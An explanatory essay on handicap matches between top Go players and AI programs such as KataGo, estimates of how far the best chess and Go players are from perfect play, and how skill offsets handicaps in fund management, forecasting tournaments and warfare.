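A test event on 14 April 2026 tried to find the right handicap by adding a stone after each game the human lost and removing one after each game the human won. PR Newswire's *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026), the organisers' announcement, sets out the rules. The program, GreenSpot, was a trial version of one its developers were preparing for a larger event. It ran on a single graphics card and played seven Korean professionals, who each had five minutes plus three 30-second periods. White received no komi.

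The organisers chose professionals from the middle of the field, ranked roughly 313th to 446th in the world. Each received 2 million won for playing, and winners received a bonus that doubled with each stone removed from the handicap, from 1 million won at six stones to 16 million at two. Each professional played only once, so none could profit by losing on purpose to get a larger handicap in a later game.

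A participant in the forum discussion *Code Name* (2026) tallied the results from the game records:

| Handicap stones | Games | Human wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

Only one order of games fits both this tally and the adjustment rule. The handicap must have started at five stones, moved between five and six for the first five games, then dropped to four and then three. The break-even handicap was therefore probably four or five stones, although seven games are too few to determine it to within a stone. The same participant had expected three or four, based on games between a professional and KataGo in 2024.

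The professionals stayed anonymous, and at least one observer doubted the quality of their play. GreenSpot may also have been better suited to the task than an ordinary program. Its developers presented it as an alternative to programs that learn only by playing against themselves, and the participant who compiled the tally wondered whether the developers had trained it to complicate positions, even if that meant playing slightly worse moves.

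### Five hours against twenty seconds

The July match gave Shin much better conditions. He had five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. In the Korean newspaper Ilgan Sports, 이 reported that the program ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards (*'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*, 2026). Shin earned 250 million won in fees and bonuses, and a car for winning at least two games.

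White received half a point of komi, so Shin started about 18.5 points ahead. The handicap and the extra time were meant to give the two sides roughly equal chances, according to the course description for Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). But most people in the Go world thought a single win would be a success for Shin, according to a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap cited in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

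| Game | Moves | Result | Points lost from Shin's starting lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | More than the whole lead |
| 19 July | almost 300 | Shin won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 | 7 |

*이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026), a report in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes the first game as another failure to overcome AI, ten years after Lee Sedol's. KataGo began with a very unusual approach to one corner. Morse says that Shin thought this meant KataGo was playing to exploit him instead of looking for the best moves. Shin responded too defensively, then felt he had to make up for it, so he invaded the centre and started a fight that he lost.

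If Morse is right, Shin probably misread his opponent and lost partly because he changed his play to suit that mistake. The organisers had apparently left the handicap mode off, but Morse considers it astoundingly unlikely that KataGo would choose that opening move without it, and he has no explanation for the move.

In the second game Shin chose the "flying knife", a long, intricate corner sequence that he had memorised from KataGo's own analysis. The sequence spared him difficult decisions and filled a corner of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Chess players who are ahead exchange pieces for much the same reason. KataGo later attacked in the middle of the board, and Shin told reporters he had thought for a while that he was losing. He found the right answer, survived the fight and played the ending accurately. Morse says no human had ever survived such a fight against a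 program of this strength.

Shin played the third game more quietly, avoiding fights and collecting territory. On move 80 he launched an attack that gave him a large area across the top and centre. Ilgan Sports reported that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 99%.

Morse saw no move in that game he would call a mistake. Shin lost his 7 points a fraction of a point at a time, and gave up some of them deliberately to simplify the position. He made about 110 moves, for an average loss of about 0.06 points per move. In the second game the average was about 0.09. At that rate Shin would have had to make nearly 200 moves to lose the whole handicap, and he made fewer than 150. These figures are net of the points KataGo gave back through its own small errors. The last moves of a game also offer less to gain than the early ones. The figures still fit the idea that a starting advantage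 lasts longer when the stronger side has fewer moves in which to overcome it.

Morse also thinks that Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo did in all three games, but that KataGo was better at judging the positions at the end of those sequences. Shin might see two ways to continue, one leaving him seven points ahead and the other nine, and be unable to tell which was which. That weakness would lose him an even game, but a player who is 18 points ahead can pick the simpler line and accept losing two points.

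### Why two stones were enough

Three games are too few to estimate the true odds well. If KataGo had a 90% chance of winning each game, as FineArt has against professionals online, Shin would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time. So the result is reasonable evidence that Shin's chances were better than theirs. It is weak evidence that the match was even, because if KataGo had a 75% chance per game, Shin would win the match one time in six. The 11.5-point margin in the last game makes a fluke less likely. But the two wins are the games in which Shin kept some of his lead, so averaging their margins would leave out the game in which he lost all of it.

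Shin's strength must explain part of the difference. Morse calls him the strongest human player in history and says he dominates Go more than Carlsen dominates chess. If he were 150 rating points stronger than the professionals who score 10% against FineArt, his expected score with two stones would be 21%, and he would win two games out of three about 11% of the time. He would need to be 380 points stronger to score 50%, which is too much to attribute to talent alone.

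Ten years of study with programs have probably helped too. Shin knew the flying knife because KataGo had worked it out, and he has studied the program closely enough to point out in his commentaries where he thinks its recommended moves are wrong. 이데일리's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes him after the match as having played his own Go instead of imitating AI. This doesn't really conflict with his having learned from KataGo, since he used its analysis in the corner and his own judgement about when to avoid a fight. But every professional can study with the same programs, so this explains why humans in general might do better than in 2019 more easily than it explains why Shin did better than his contemporaries.

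Shin's long time limit was a smaller advantage than it appears. The second game lasted 4 hours 50 minutes and the third 3 hours 20 minutes. If KataGo took its full 20 seconds every time, Shin averaged only about a minute and a half per move, and he finished the third game with more than an hour and a half unused. FineArt's opponents get up to a minute per move. Shin benefited mostly from being able to spend ten minutes on one critical decision and a few seconds on an obvious one, which may matter a lot when a single misjudged fight can decide the game. In chess, Leela's rating at a fixed handicap was 300 to 600 points lower in slower games than in blitz, but nobody has made the same comparison for Go.

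KataGo's settings are the most serious reason not to treat the match as a measurement of what a program can do. Morse thinks Shin won the third game by so much because KataGo played less aggressively than it should in a handicap game. He also thinks the handicap mode could have won the second game for KataGo by making the fight harder for Shin. People running KataGo at home with more search found different moves during that fight. There is no published figure for how much the mode helps against a professional. Leela gained at least 200 rating points from learning to play without a knight. If the mode gave KataGo 200 points, Shin's expected score in an otherwise even match would fall to 24%.

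The April event supports the same conclusion. Its professionals needed two or three more stones than Shin did. They are certainly weaker than he is, but all nine professional grades fit within 2.4 stones on the European scale, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The fast time limit and GreenSpot's preparation for handicap games probably contributed.

The sponsors, whom Morse describes as wealthy Korean fans of Shin and of AI, intend to repeat the match every year. For 2027 they may keep the two stones but turn on the handicap mode and let KataGo calculate during the human's time. Changing both settings at once would show whether two stones are still enough, but not which setting mattered more. If Shin wins again, the sponsors might reduce the handicap, perhaps to an even game without komi. Shin has said he would like to start from a worse position next time.

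### Is two stones a small handicap?

Some people who follow AI research were astonished that the gap was so narrow. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, its successor AlphaGo Zero had beaten that version 100–0 a year later, and KataGo is probably stronger than either. Given this progress, they expected the best program of 2026 to be far ahead of any human.

Morse says that no human has a chance against KataGo in an even game. In the third game, Shin lost only 7 points of his initial 18-point lead, about what Black gains from moving first without komi. Morse expressly rejects the conclusion that Shin could therefore have made a close game of it without handicap stones. Shin could give up points for safety only because he started with that lead.

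A program can win every game without being many stones stronger than its opponent. Near the top of the European scale, a player who is one stone stronger wins 85% of even games. Two handicap stones are worth one and a half moves. If that is the true difference between KataGo and Shin, extending the European formula beyond the best professionals implies that KataGo would win about 98% of even games, a lead of roughly 650 Elo points. Counting each stone as a flat 300 Elo points gives a lead of 450. Both figures are only rough guides, because the formula comes from games between humans. Under either estimate, AlphaGo Zero could beat an older version 100–0 while being only two or three stones stronger.

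The two-stone handicap is worth about 5% of the points available, and it gave Shin the equivalent of one and a half extra moves out of more than a hundred. That is a small part of the game, but it represents more than half the difference in skill between the lowest professional grade and the highest. If KataGo is within a stone of perfect play, as Morse believes, the gap in skill between it and Shin could hardly have been much wider.

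The match fits poorly with the simple claim that the stronger side can overcome larger handicaps in deeper games. Go has the most skill levels of any classic board game for which they have been counted, yet the best program could not beat the best human after giving him two stones. This is because nearly all of those levels lie below Shin. A lead of 450 to 650 Elo points is six to nine levels, compared with more than 30 between a beginner and a top professional. In chess, engines add about nine levels above the best humans. On this evidence, Go is no deeper than chess above the level of the best humans.

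The rest of Go's depth is visible in the larger handicaps that KataGo can give weaker players. Morse, a strong amateur, practises against KataGo with 35 extra points, nearly twice Shin's starting lead. Since one of the best professionals can give a 1 dan amateur nine stones, KataGo could presumably give the same amateur ten or more. The number of stones KataGo can give depends far more on the opponent's place in the chain of skill levels than on the chain's total length.

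## How far the best players are from perfect play in chess and Go

KataGo failed to overcome a two-stone handicap against Shin, but a better program might succeed. The largest handicap any program could overcome against him depends on his headroom, the distance between his play and perfect play. If a perfect player would gain 30 points on him over a game, no player can give him 40 points and expect to break even unless it provokes errors he wouldn't normally make.

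Nobody has solved chess or full-board Go, so the distance between the best players and perfect play is uncertain. Researchers have tried to estimate it from the size of players' errors, the results of engines, and positions whose answers are known.

### Extrapolating to zero error

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, inferred players' ratings from their moves alone. They took games between players rated close to the same multiple of 100, from 1600 to 2700, and had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 moves in each position. They then modelled each class of player as someone who picks moves at random but is less likely to pick bad ones. If the best move has probability p₀, a move that is worse by δ has probability

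p = p₀^(e^((δ/s)^c))

Here δ is the loss in pawns, scaled down for large errors and for positions where one side is already ahead. A player with a small s distinguishes well between moves of similar value, and a player with a large c rarely makes serious mistakes. Suppose a level position has only two legal moves, one a pawn worse than the other. In the model, with the fitted values of s and c, a 2700 player has a 90% chance of choosing the better move and a 1600 player has a 79% chance.

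Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, used the model to calculate the average error that each class would make in a fixed set of positions. It fell from 0.088 pawns per move at 2200 to 0.057 at 2700. A straight line through the six classes in that range gave

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

A player who made no errors would therefore be rated 3571. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen, still the top-rated human, at 2804 in December 2026. He would be 767 points, or about 11 skill levels, below perfect play.

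The line was fitted to players whose ratings spanned only 500 points, and it extends about 870 points beyond the strongest of them. Regan and colleagues supported the result with a separate argument. If a player rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against a perfect opponent, the player scores 1%, which means the opponent can't be rated above about 3600. But the draw rate is a guess, and a rate of one in 500 would raise the limit to about 4000.

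Players can also make only small errors because the positions are easy. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, Regan (2012) estimated that the quality of play in games 10 to 29 of the 1984 world championship match corresponded to a rating of 3002, although Karpov and Kasparov were both rated about 2710. Nearly all of those games were draws.

### Why a stronger engine changes the estimate

Regan repeated the extrapolation with newer engines and millions more positions. *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016) used Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7, and *A Strange Horizon* (2019) used Stockfish 9.

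| Engine that measured the errors | Errors | Fitted line | Rating at zero error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3 | Scaled | Straight | 3571 |
| Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7 | Unscaled | Straight | At most 3200 |
| Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7 | Scaled | Straight | Near 3400 |
| Stockfish 9 | Scaled | Straight | Under 3300 |
| Stockfish 9 | Scaled | Curved | About 3500 |

A leading engine list rated Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7 at about 3350, so the unscaled errors implied a rating for perfect play below the engines' own. A reader objected that zero error means only full agreement with the engine, so the line gives the engine's rating. Regan accepted that the line estimates perfect play as judged by that engine. He added that stronger engines and deeper searches had generally lowered the estimate.

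An imperfect engine can make the estimate too high or too low. If it counts some good moves as errors, even a perfect player would have an average error above zero, so the line reaches zero at too high a rating. If it misses errors that it would have made itself, strong players look closer to perfect than they are, and the line reaches zero at too low a rating. A better engine reduces both distortions, so using one could raise or lower the estimate.

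Another measure is how often players choose the engine's top-ranked move. When Regan fitted a curve to it, complete agreement corresponded to a rating of about 1950, which is far too low for perfect play. The best engines agree with one another only about 75% of the time, so complete agreement with one of them isn't a sign of perfection.

The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes from Regan's course, reports a straight-line estimate of only 3193 from games played in late 2024. Regan attributes much of the confusion to the limited search used to measure errors, which plays at roughly 3100 to 3200. The method can distinguish humans from engines, but he considers it reliable only up to about 3100. Above that level, it can't measure how far anyone is from perfect play.

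### How much better could the best engine be?

If the best engine is stronger than any human, the gap between a top player and perfect play must be at least as large as the engine's lead over that player. The size of that lead depends on the rating list. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish separately at short, long and very long time limits. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, has a list for fast games, and *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the group's results for two variants with shuffled starting positions.

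| List | Stockfish version | Rating | Lead over Carlsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index, short games | 18 | 3553 | 749 |
| Computer Chess Index, very long games | 18 | 3665 | 861 |
| CCRL, fast games | 17.1 | 3792 | 988 |
| CCRL, Chess324 variant | 18 | 3829 | 1,025 |
| CCRL, Fischer random chess | 18 | 4093 | 1,289 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because engine and human ratings come from separate pools of players. In 2020, Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 would be an even match for the human champion in a classical game if the champion had 1,000 times as much thinking time. If the champion had two hours, Stockfish would have about seven seconds for the whole game.

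Go has the same problem in a more extreme form. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used two KataGo networks, rated 13,488 and 7,098 in the project's own games. Taken literally, the difference implies odds of about 10^16 to 1 in favour of the stronger network. Neither rating can be compared with a professional's. The two-stone match suggests that KataGo leads Shin by roughly 450 to 650 points on a human scale.

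Regan's course notes derive an upper limit on the rating of perfect play from the idea of a "top-class" player, one that scores at least 25% against every possible opponent. No opponent can be more than about 200 rating points stronger than such a player. Regan thinks the best chess engines may meet this standard in games with two hours per side plus 30 seconds a move, provided they vary their play a little. Without variation, an opponent who knew the engine could steer the game into positions where it makes mistakes. If Stockfish 17 meets the standard, perfect play is rated no higher than the 3800s.

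The limit depends entirely on how often the engine could hold a draw. The next table assumes that it never wins:

| Games the engine draws against a perfect opponent | Engine's score | Opponent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 35 |
| 50% | 25% | 191 |
| 20% | 10% | 382 |
| 2% | 1% | 798 |

Engines often draw with one another. In a tournament reported by SCCT (2025), 93% of games ended in draws, and the top four engines finished within 12 points of one another. This suggests that chess is hard to lose at that level, but engines may also draw because they overlook the same things, which a perfect opponent would not.

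Stockfish is still improving, and its test results show that it isn't perfect. Its developers play each opening twice, with the engines swapping colours. A perfect player can't lose such a pair overall, because an opening that is lost for one colour is won for the other. The release notes for version 19 report a gain of up to 44 rating points over version 18 and more than three times as many pairs won as lost. Version 18 therefore makes errors, and version 19 does too, since it lost some pairs.

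The gains are smaller when the engines have longer to think. Between versions 11 and 18, Stockfish gained 395 points at the Computer Chess Index's short time limit but only 225 at its longest. This would happen if both versions were approaching a ceiling, but it could also happen because games with more thinking time are harder to win.

### KataGo on solved endgames

An engine can beat every human and still make many errors, because humans make more. For example, Husna and Müller recount that when researchers solved Awari, a board game in which players sow and capture seeds, they found that the two best programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. People had assumed that both were almost perfect.

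Husna and Müller tested KataGo on 22 Go endgame puzzles in which White moves first and can win by half a point. Secure stones divide the board into separate areas, so an exact solver can analyse each area and combine the results. KataGo found a winning move in 58% of the puzzles with no search and in 74% when it searched 100 positions per move.

More search helped at first, but then the success rate fell. In one puzzle, KataGo never put the chance of winning above 40% for any move, although one move wins by force. In another, it found a winning move after searching about 1,600 positions but later switched to a losing one. KataGo did better in full games against the solver, but those games started from mostly easier positions. It kept 91% of its wins in one set and all of them in another.

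KataGo often went wrong in long corridors of similar value, where it chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. Such an error probably gives up about a point, which is enough to lose a puzzle that White can win by only half a point. A program could make several such errors in a game and still be within one stone, or about 13 points, of perfect play. The puzzles are also unusually hard, so KataGo's failure rate on them is weak evidence of how well it plays ordinary endgames.

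The programs trained to attack KataGo found much larger errors. Husna and Müller cite scores of over 99% for such a program when KataGo used no search and over 97% when it used some. A score of 97% equals a lead of about 600 rating points, so that version of KataGo was far from top-class by Regan's definition. But the attacking program lost to a beginner, so its lead can't be added to KataGo's lead over humans.

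These errors occurred in positions that normal opponents almost never created, so KataGo's average error in normal games would not have revealed them. Nobody can show that later training has removed every such weakness. KataGo may therefore play close to perfectly against professionals but very far from perfectly in the worst case.

### Three stones against God

Before strong Go programs existed, professionals used to say that a top professional would need about three handicap stones against God, their name for a perfect player. Three stones are worth two and a half moves, or a little over 30 points.

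The estimate has held up well. Shin's match suggests that KataGo is about one and a half moves better than he is. If KataGo is within one move of perfect play, as Nate Morse's guess of one stone implies, then Shin is at most two and a half moves from perfect play, which corresponds to a handicap of exactly three stones.

The European rating formula suggests a similar figure. The odds it predicts become infinite against an opponent rated 3300, which is 3.6 ranks above a professional 9 dan's 2940. This is only weak support, because the formula was designed to describe games between people.

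Most professionals would probably need more than three stones, judging by their results against FineArt and GreenSpot, although those games were fast. A perfect player who also knew how to provoke human errors might give even Shin more than three stones.

The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of KataGo's own distance from perfect play. Researchers could estimate this distance by finding the handicap at which KataGo plays evenly against a copy with ten times as much search, then repeating the test with another tenfold increase each time. If the first increase was worth half a move and each later one was worth half as much as the one before, the total would be one move. The test would miss any errors that KataGo makes at every level of search, like those it makes in some of the endgame puzzles.

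### Why handicaps shrink while pieces gain value

Gwern argues that the handicap needed to even a match must shrink to zero as both players approach perfect play, because the game stays the same and there is a limit to how well anyone can play it. If the weaker of two Go players loses b points a game through errors and the stronger loses a, a handicap of b − a points makes the match even. That handicap can never exceed b, so a weaker player who makes almost no errors needs almost no handicap, however strong the opponent.

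Yet a missing knight or an extra stone is worth more rating points among stronger players. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns how many stones separate two players and the second concerns how many rating points each stone is worth, as the Go figures from the European formula show. A player wins 60% of games when their average advantage is about a quarter of the typical swing in the final margin.

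| Level | Typical swing | Points between players one skill level apart | Rating value of one stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 93 | 24 | 39 |
| 10 kyu | 64 | 16 | 57 |
| 1 dan | 37 | 9 | 97 |
| 6 dan | 20 | 5 | 187 |
| Top professional | 13 | 3 | 298 |

As the swings get smaller, each point on the board decides more games, so a smaller difference in points separates one skill level from the next.

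Labelle's curve shows the same pattern in chess. One skill level is worth about a pawn at a rating of 1000 but only a sixth of a pawn at 2800, where a pawn is worth 410 points. If perfect play is 1,000 points above Carlsen, the gap is worth about two and a half pawns. Even a perfect player might then be unable to overcome a knight handicap against him in a slow game without targeting his particular weaknesses. Leela's lopsided results against elite players after giving up a knight are consistent with this, because the games were blitz, where humans play much worse, and Leela was trained to provoke errors.

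Draws complicate the argument slightly in chess. Two perfect players would presumably draw an even game, and probably also draw if one of them started with a trivial disadvantage. A range of small handicaps would then leave the match even.

### What to believe for each game

In chess, the results of games between engines deserve the most weight. They put the best engine roughly 750 to 1,000 points above Carlsen, and the range is uncertain mainly because the rating scales don't match. Regan's 25% standard would add at most another 200. Carlsen could then improve by somewhere between 750 and 1,200 points, or 11 to 17 skill levels. The extrapolations to zero error deserve little weight because using a curve instead of a straight line changes the answer by more than 200 points.

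In Go, handicap games are the best guide, and they are easier to interpret in stones than in rating points. A reasonable estimate is that Shin would need a handicap of about three stones in a slow game against a perfect player who doesn't aim at his weaknesses. That gap could be 750 rating points at a flat 300 per stone, or about 1,400 by the European formula. The solved endgames are the only direct evidence of KataGo's errors in normal-looking positions, but they cover the last few points of the game. Nobody has a comparable test for the opening and middle game, where most of the remaining gap to perfect play probably is.

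## Skill and resources in investing, forecasting and war

Board games have fixed rules, agreed results and thousands of rated players. Contests outside games usually lack at least one of these, so their skill levels have to be inferred indirectly, from how often the better side wins and how large a shortage of money, information or troops the more skilled side has overcome.

### Mutual funds against the market

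A fund manager competes against a benchmark, such as an index of the whole stock market, which anyone can match cheaply by holding all the stocks in it. Suppose a manager beats the benchmark by an average of 2.5 percentage points a year, and this yearly margin has a standard deviation of 5 points. The manager's edge is then half a standard deviation, so if the margins follow a bell curve, the manager is ahead in Φ(0.5) = 69% of years. By the square-root rule, the edge over ten years is 0.5 × √10 = 1.58 standard deviations, so the manager is ahead in just over 94% of ten-year periods.

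Few managers are this good. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied 3,156 actively managed US stock funds from 1984 to 2006. They subtracted each fund's average edge from its monthly returns, then drew months at random 10,000 times to see how widely luck alone would spread the funds' results. Before expenses, the real results were more spread out at both ends than luck alone would produce. The simulations matched them best when the funds were given true skill with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points a year. By that estimate, about 2.3% of funds have an edge above 2.5 percentage points a year.

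Expenses use up most of this. As a group, the funds roughly matched the market before expenses and trailed it by about one percentage point a year after them. About 30% of the funds had beaten their benchmarks after costs, but Fama and French attribute most of these records to luck. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten the benchmarks by more than 3.3 points a year over their time in the sample. When Fama and French simulated funds whose managers all had just enough skill to cover costs, the simulated funds at that rank did better than the real ones in about 90% of runs.

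The average error in estimating a fund's edge was 3.4 points a year, even though the average fund had more than nine years of returns. If the errors of two funds are independent, a fund whose skill is one standard deviation higher has the better record only 60% of the time, a gap of one skill level. A chain of funds, each one level above the last, would therefore have only five members between two standard deviations below average and two above, even if each contest lasted nine years.

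Fama and French's test may understate the skill of the best managers. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that it can fail to detect skill even when some funds earn large returns for the risk they take. Still, Swedroe, in *Sorting Luck From Skill*, reports an estimate that about 92% of the variation in funds' performance in a single year is noise.

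Fund rankings are also unstable. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, tracks them for S&P Dow Jones Indices, which licenses indexes to the funds that compete with active managers. None of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years. Of those in the top half, 4.5% stayed there throughout, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. But over three years, 29% of the top quarter in 2023 stayed there through 2025, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Canada Persistence Scorecard* also found mixed results. Persistence was higher than chance over three years in five of seven categories, but lower than chance over consecutive five-year periods in all seven.

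Both figures are imperfect evidence about skill. Nearly half of the US large-company funds in the bottom quarter for 2020–22 finished in the top quarter for 2023–25, while only 6% of the previous top quarter did so. If the results had been independent luck, both groups would have had about the same chance. Funds that hold similar stocks probably rise and fall together as those stocks go in and out of favour. These swings can look like skill over three years or hide real skill over five.

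### Catching up with a richer rival

Even a manager with a real edge is slow to catch up with a richer rival. If the manager's annual return is 2.5 percentage points higher than that of a rival who starts with twice as much money, catching up takes about 30 years. If the rival starts with ten times as much, it takes nearly a century.

Much larger edges exist outside mutual funds. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) reports that Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which trades by computer, earned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Money growing at that rate increases tenfold in about four and a half years. But Medallion regularly pays out its profits to stay small, because its methods work only up to a certain fund size.

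Success attracts money, which makes skill harder to see. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that investors keep adding money to a skilled manager's fund until its size cancels the manager's advantage. Fama and French reject most of that model's predictions. They did find that the best of the larger funds showed less skill than the best funds overall, but they hesitate to attribute this to size.

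Investing in public stocks therefore looks shallow among professionals. It is also shallow below them, because a novice who buys an index fund gets the market's average return without judging any stock, whereas a chess novice has no easy way to play the average grandmaster's moves. The number of skill levels above the typical professional is much less certain, because managers who compete with one another and read the same reports may be close in skill, and Medallion's record suggests that some people have found a way to be much better.

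### The best 2% of forecasters

Forecasting tournaments are closer to rated games, because many people answer the same questions. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it with thousands of online volunteers. Each year the project selected the most accurate 2% and called them superforecasters.

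The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. Tetlock's *How much better can we get* gives the examples of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and a 50% forecast, which scores 0.50 either way. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, random guessing would have scored 0.53 in the second year, and the best superforecaster, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14.

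About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all the volunteers, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. If each person's skill stayed the same and the luck in the two years was independent, that correlation equals skill's share of the variance, which leaves about 35% for luck, similar to its share in a baseball season.

Under the same assumptions, a forecaster one standard deviation more skilled than another would come out ahead in 83% of years. The table compares the resulting rough skill chain with those for the funds and for three games, using the spread of ratings that Duersch and colleagues measured. Each chain runs from two standard deviations below the average competitor to two above, in steps of 60%.

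| Contest | Players in the chain |
|---|---|
| One game of Go | 16 |
| One year of the Good Judgment Project | 16 |
| One game of chess | 10 |
| A mutual fund's record, about nine years | 5 |
| One two-player poker tournament | 2 |

The forecasting figure is probably too high as a measure of judgment alone, because some volunteers worked harder than others and the project gave some of them training or teammates. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, whereas lucky winners would have fallen back towards the average. But they had also moved into teams of other superforecasters. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, list these elite teams among five reasons for the project's success, so part of the superforecasters'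 lead came from working with each other.

Skill also overcame a handicap in information. The project's combined forecasts beat an average of ordinary forecasters by more than 60%. According to AI Impacts, they also beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts by 25 to 30%, even though the analysts could read classified material. Having thousands of forecasts to combine is itself a resource, but individual superforecasters did almost as well as the combination.

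### Seeing 300 days ahead

Skill in forecasting can also overcome a handicap in time. Superforecasters predicting events 300 days away were more accurate than regular forecasters predicting events 100 days away. Tetlock's slides give the comparison as 400 days for superforecaster teams and 150 days for regular forecasters.

The advantage shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. Suppose a candidate leads by 4 points, and in a typical month new events shift the race by 2 points in a random direction. Someone who knows the lead exactly and always picks the leader is right 98% of the time one month ahead, 84% at four months, 69% at 16 months and 60% at five years. Someone who knows nothing is right half the time at any range, so complete knowledge of the present adds 48 percentage points to accuracy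 at one month but only 10 at five years.

Geopolitical forecasting looks fairly deep on one-year questions but shallow on five-year ones. Small edges add up, so enough five-year questions could still separate good forecasters from bad ones, but the answers arrive so slowly that forecasters get little practice and observers have few results to judge them by.

### Forecasters and AI systems in 2026

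ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On the market questions, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

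Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with people who had stopped forecasting. The institute adjusts statistically for the different questions, but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Another problem is that forecasters can see the current market price on the market questions and copy it. As with index funds, copying everyone else's judgment is hard to improve on. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

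Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids relying on old human forecasts by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. It hides the professionals' answers from the bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance, though four of the professionals finished ahead of every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was 20 points.

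Shorter tournaments, such as the Metaculus Cup with its roughly fifty questions a season, show how much luck remains. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by late August bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds forecasting bots, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

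Nobody knows how much better forecasts could get than those of the best human forecasters. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events. The 2026 results fit that view, but they would also fit if AI were improving steadily and just now passing the human level. If the bots pull clearly ahead over the next few seasons, that will show that people were not near the limit of forecasting accuracy.

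A forecasting edge can quickly make up for a lack of money, though the opportunity may not last. The founder of one forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, a roughly 57,000-fold gain. The figures are his own, and he didn't expect to repeat the result because his system had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

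### Numbers and skill on the battlefield

In war, the natural measure of a handicap is how far the more skilled side can be outnumbered and still win. Trevor Dupuy, a US Army colonel turned historian, tried to measure this with a model he described in *Numbers, Predictions and War* (1979). The model adds up each side's weapons and troops and adjusts for terrain, weather, defensive positions and other circumstances. Dupuy compared its predictions with the outcomes of real battles and attributed the difference to combat effectiveness.

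Dupuy estimated that German ground troops were roughly 20% more effective than the British and American troops they fought in 1943 and 1944, and that Israeli forces were about twice as effective as Egyptian ones in 1967 and 1973. Advantages of this size matter in a battle between similar forces, but they are small compared with the differences in numbers and supplies that states can bring to a long war, and Germany lost despite its advantage.

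How far outnumbered more effective troops can be and still fight evenly also depends on how a model weights force size. Dupuy's model multiplies effectiveness by force size, so troops who are twice as effective can fight evenly when outnumbered two to one. In a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, every soldier can fire at any enemy, and strength is effectiveness times the square of force size. The same troops could then fight evenly when outnumbered by only about 1.4 to one.

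Dupuy's figures may reflect more than skill, because they include the effect of anything his model leaves out or weighs wrongly. John Sloan Brown, an American officer and historian, argued in 1986 that Dupuy's sample contained too many of the better German divisions.

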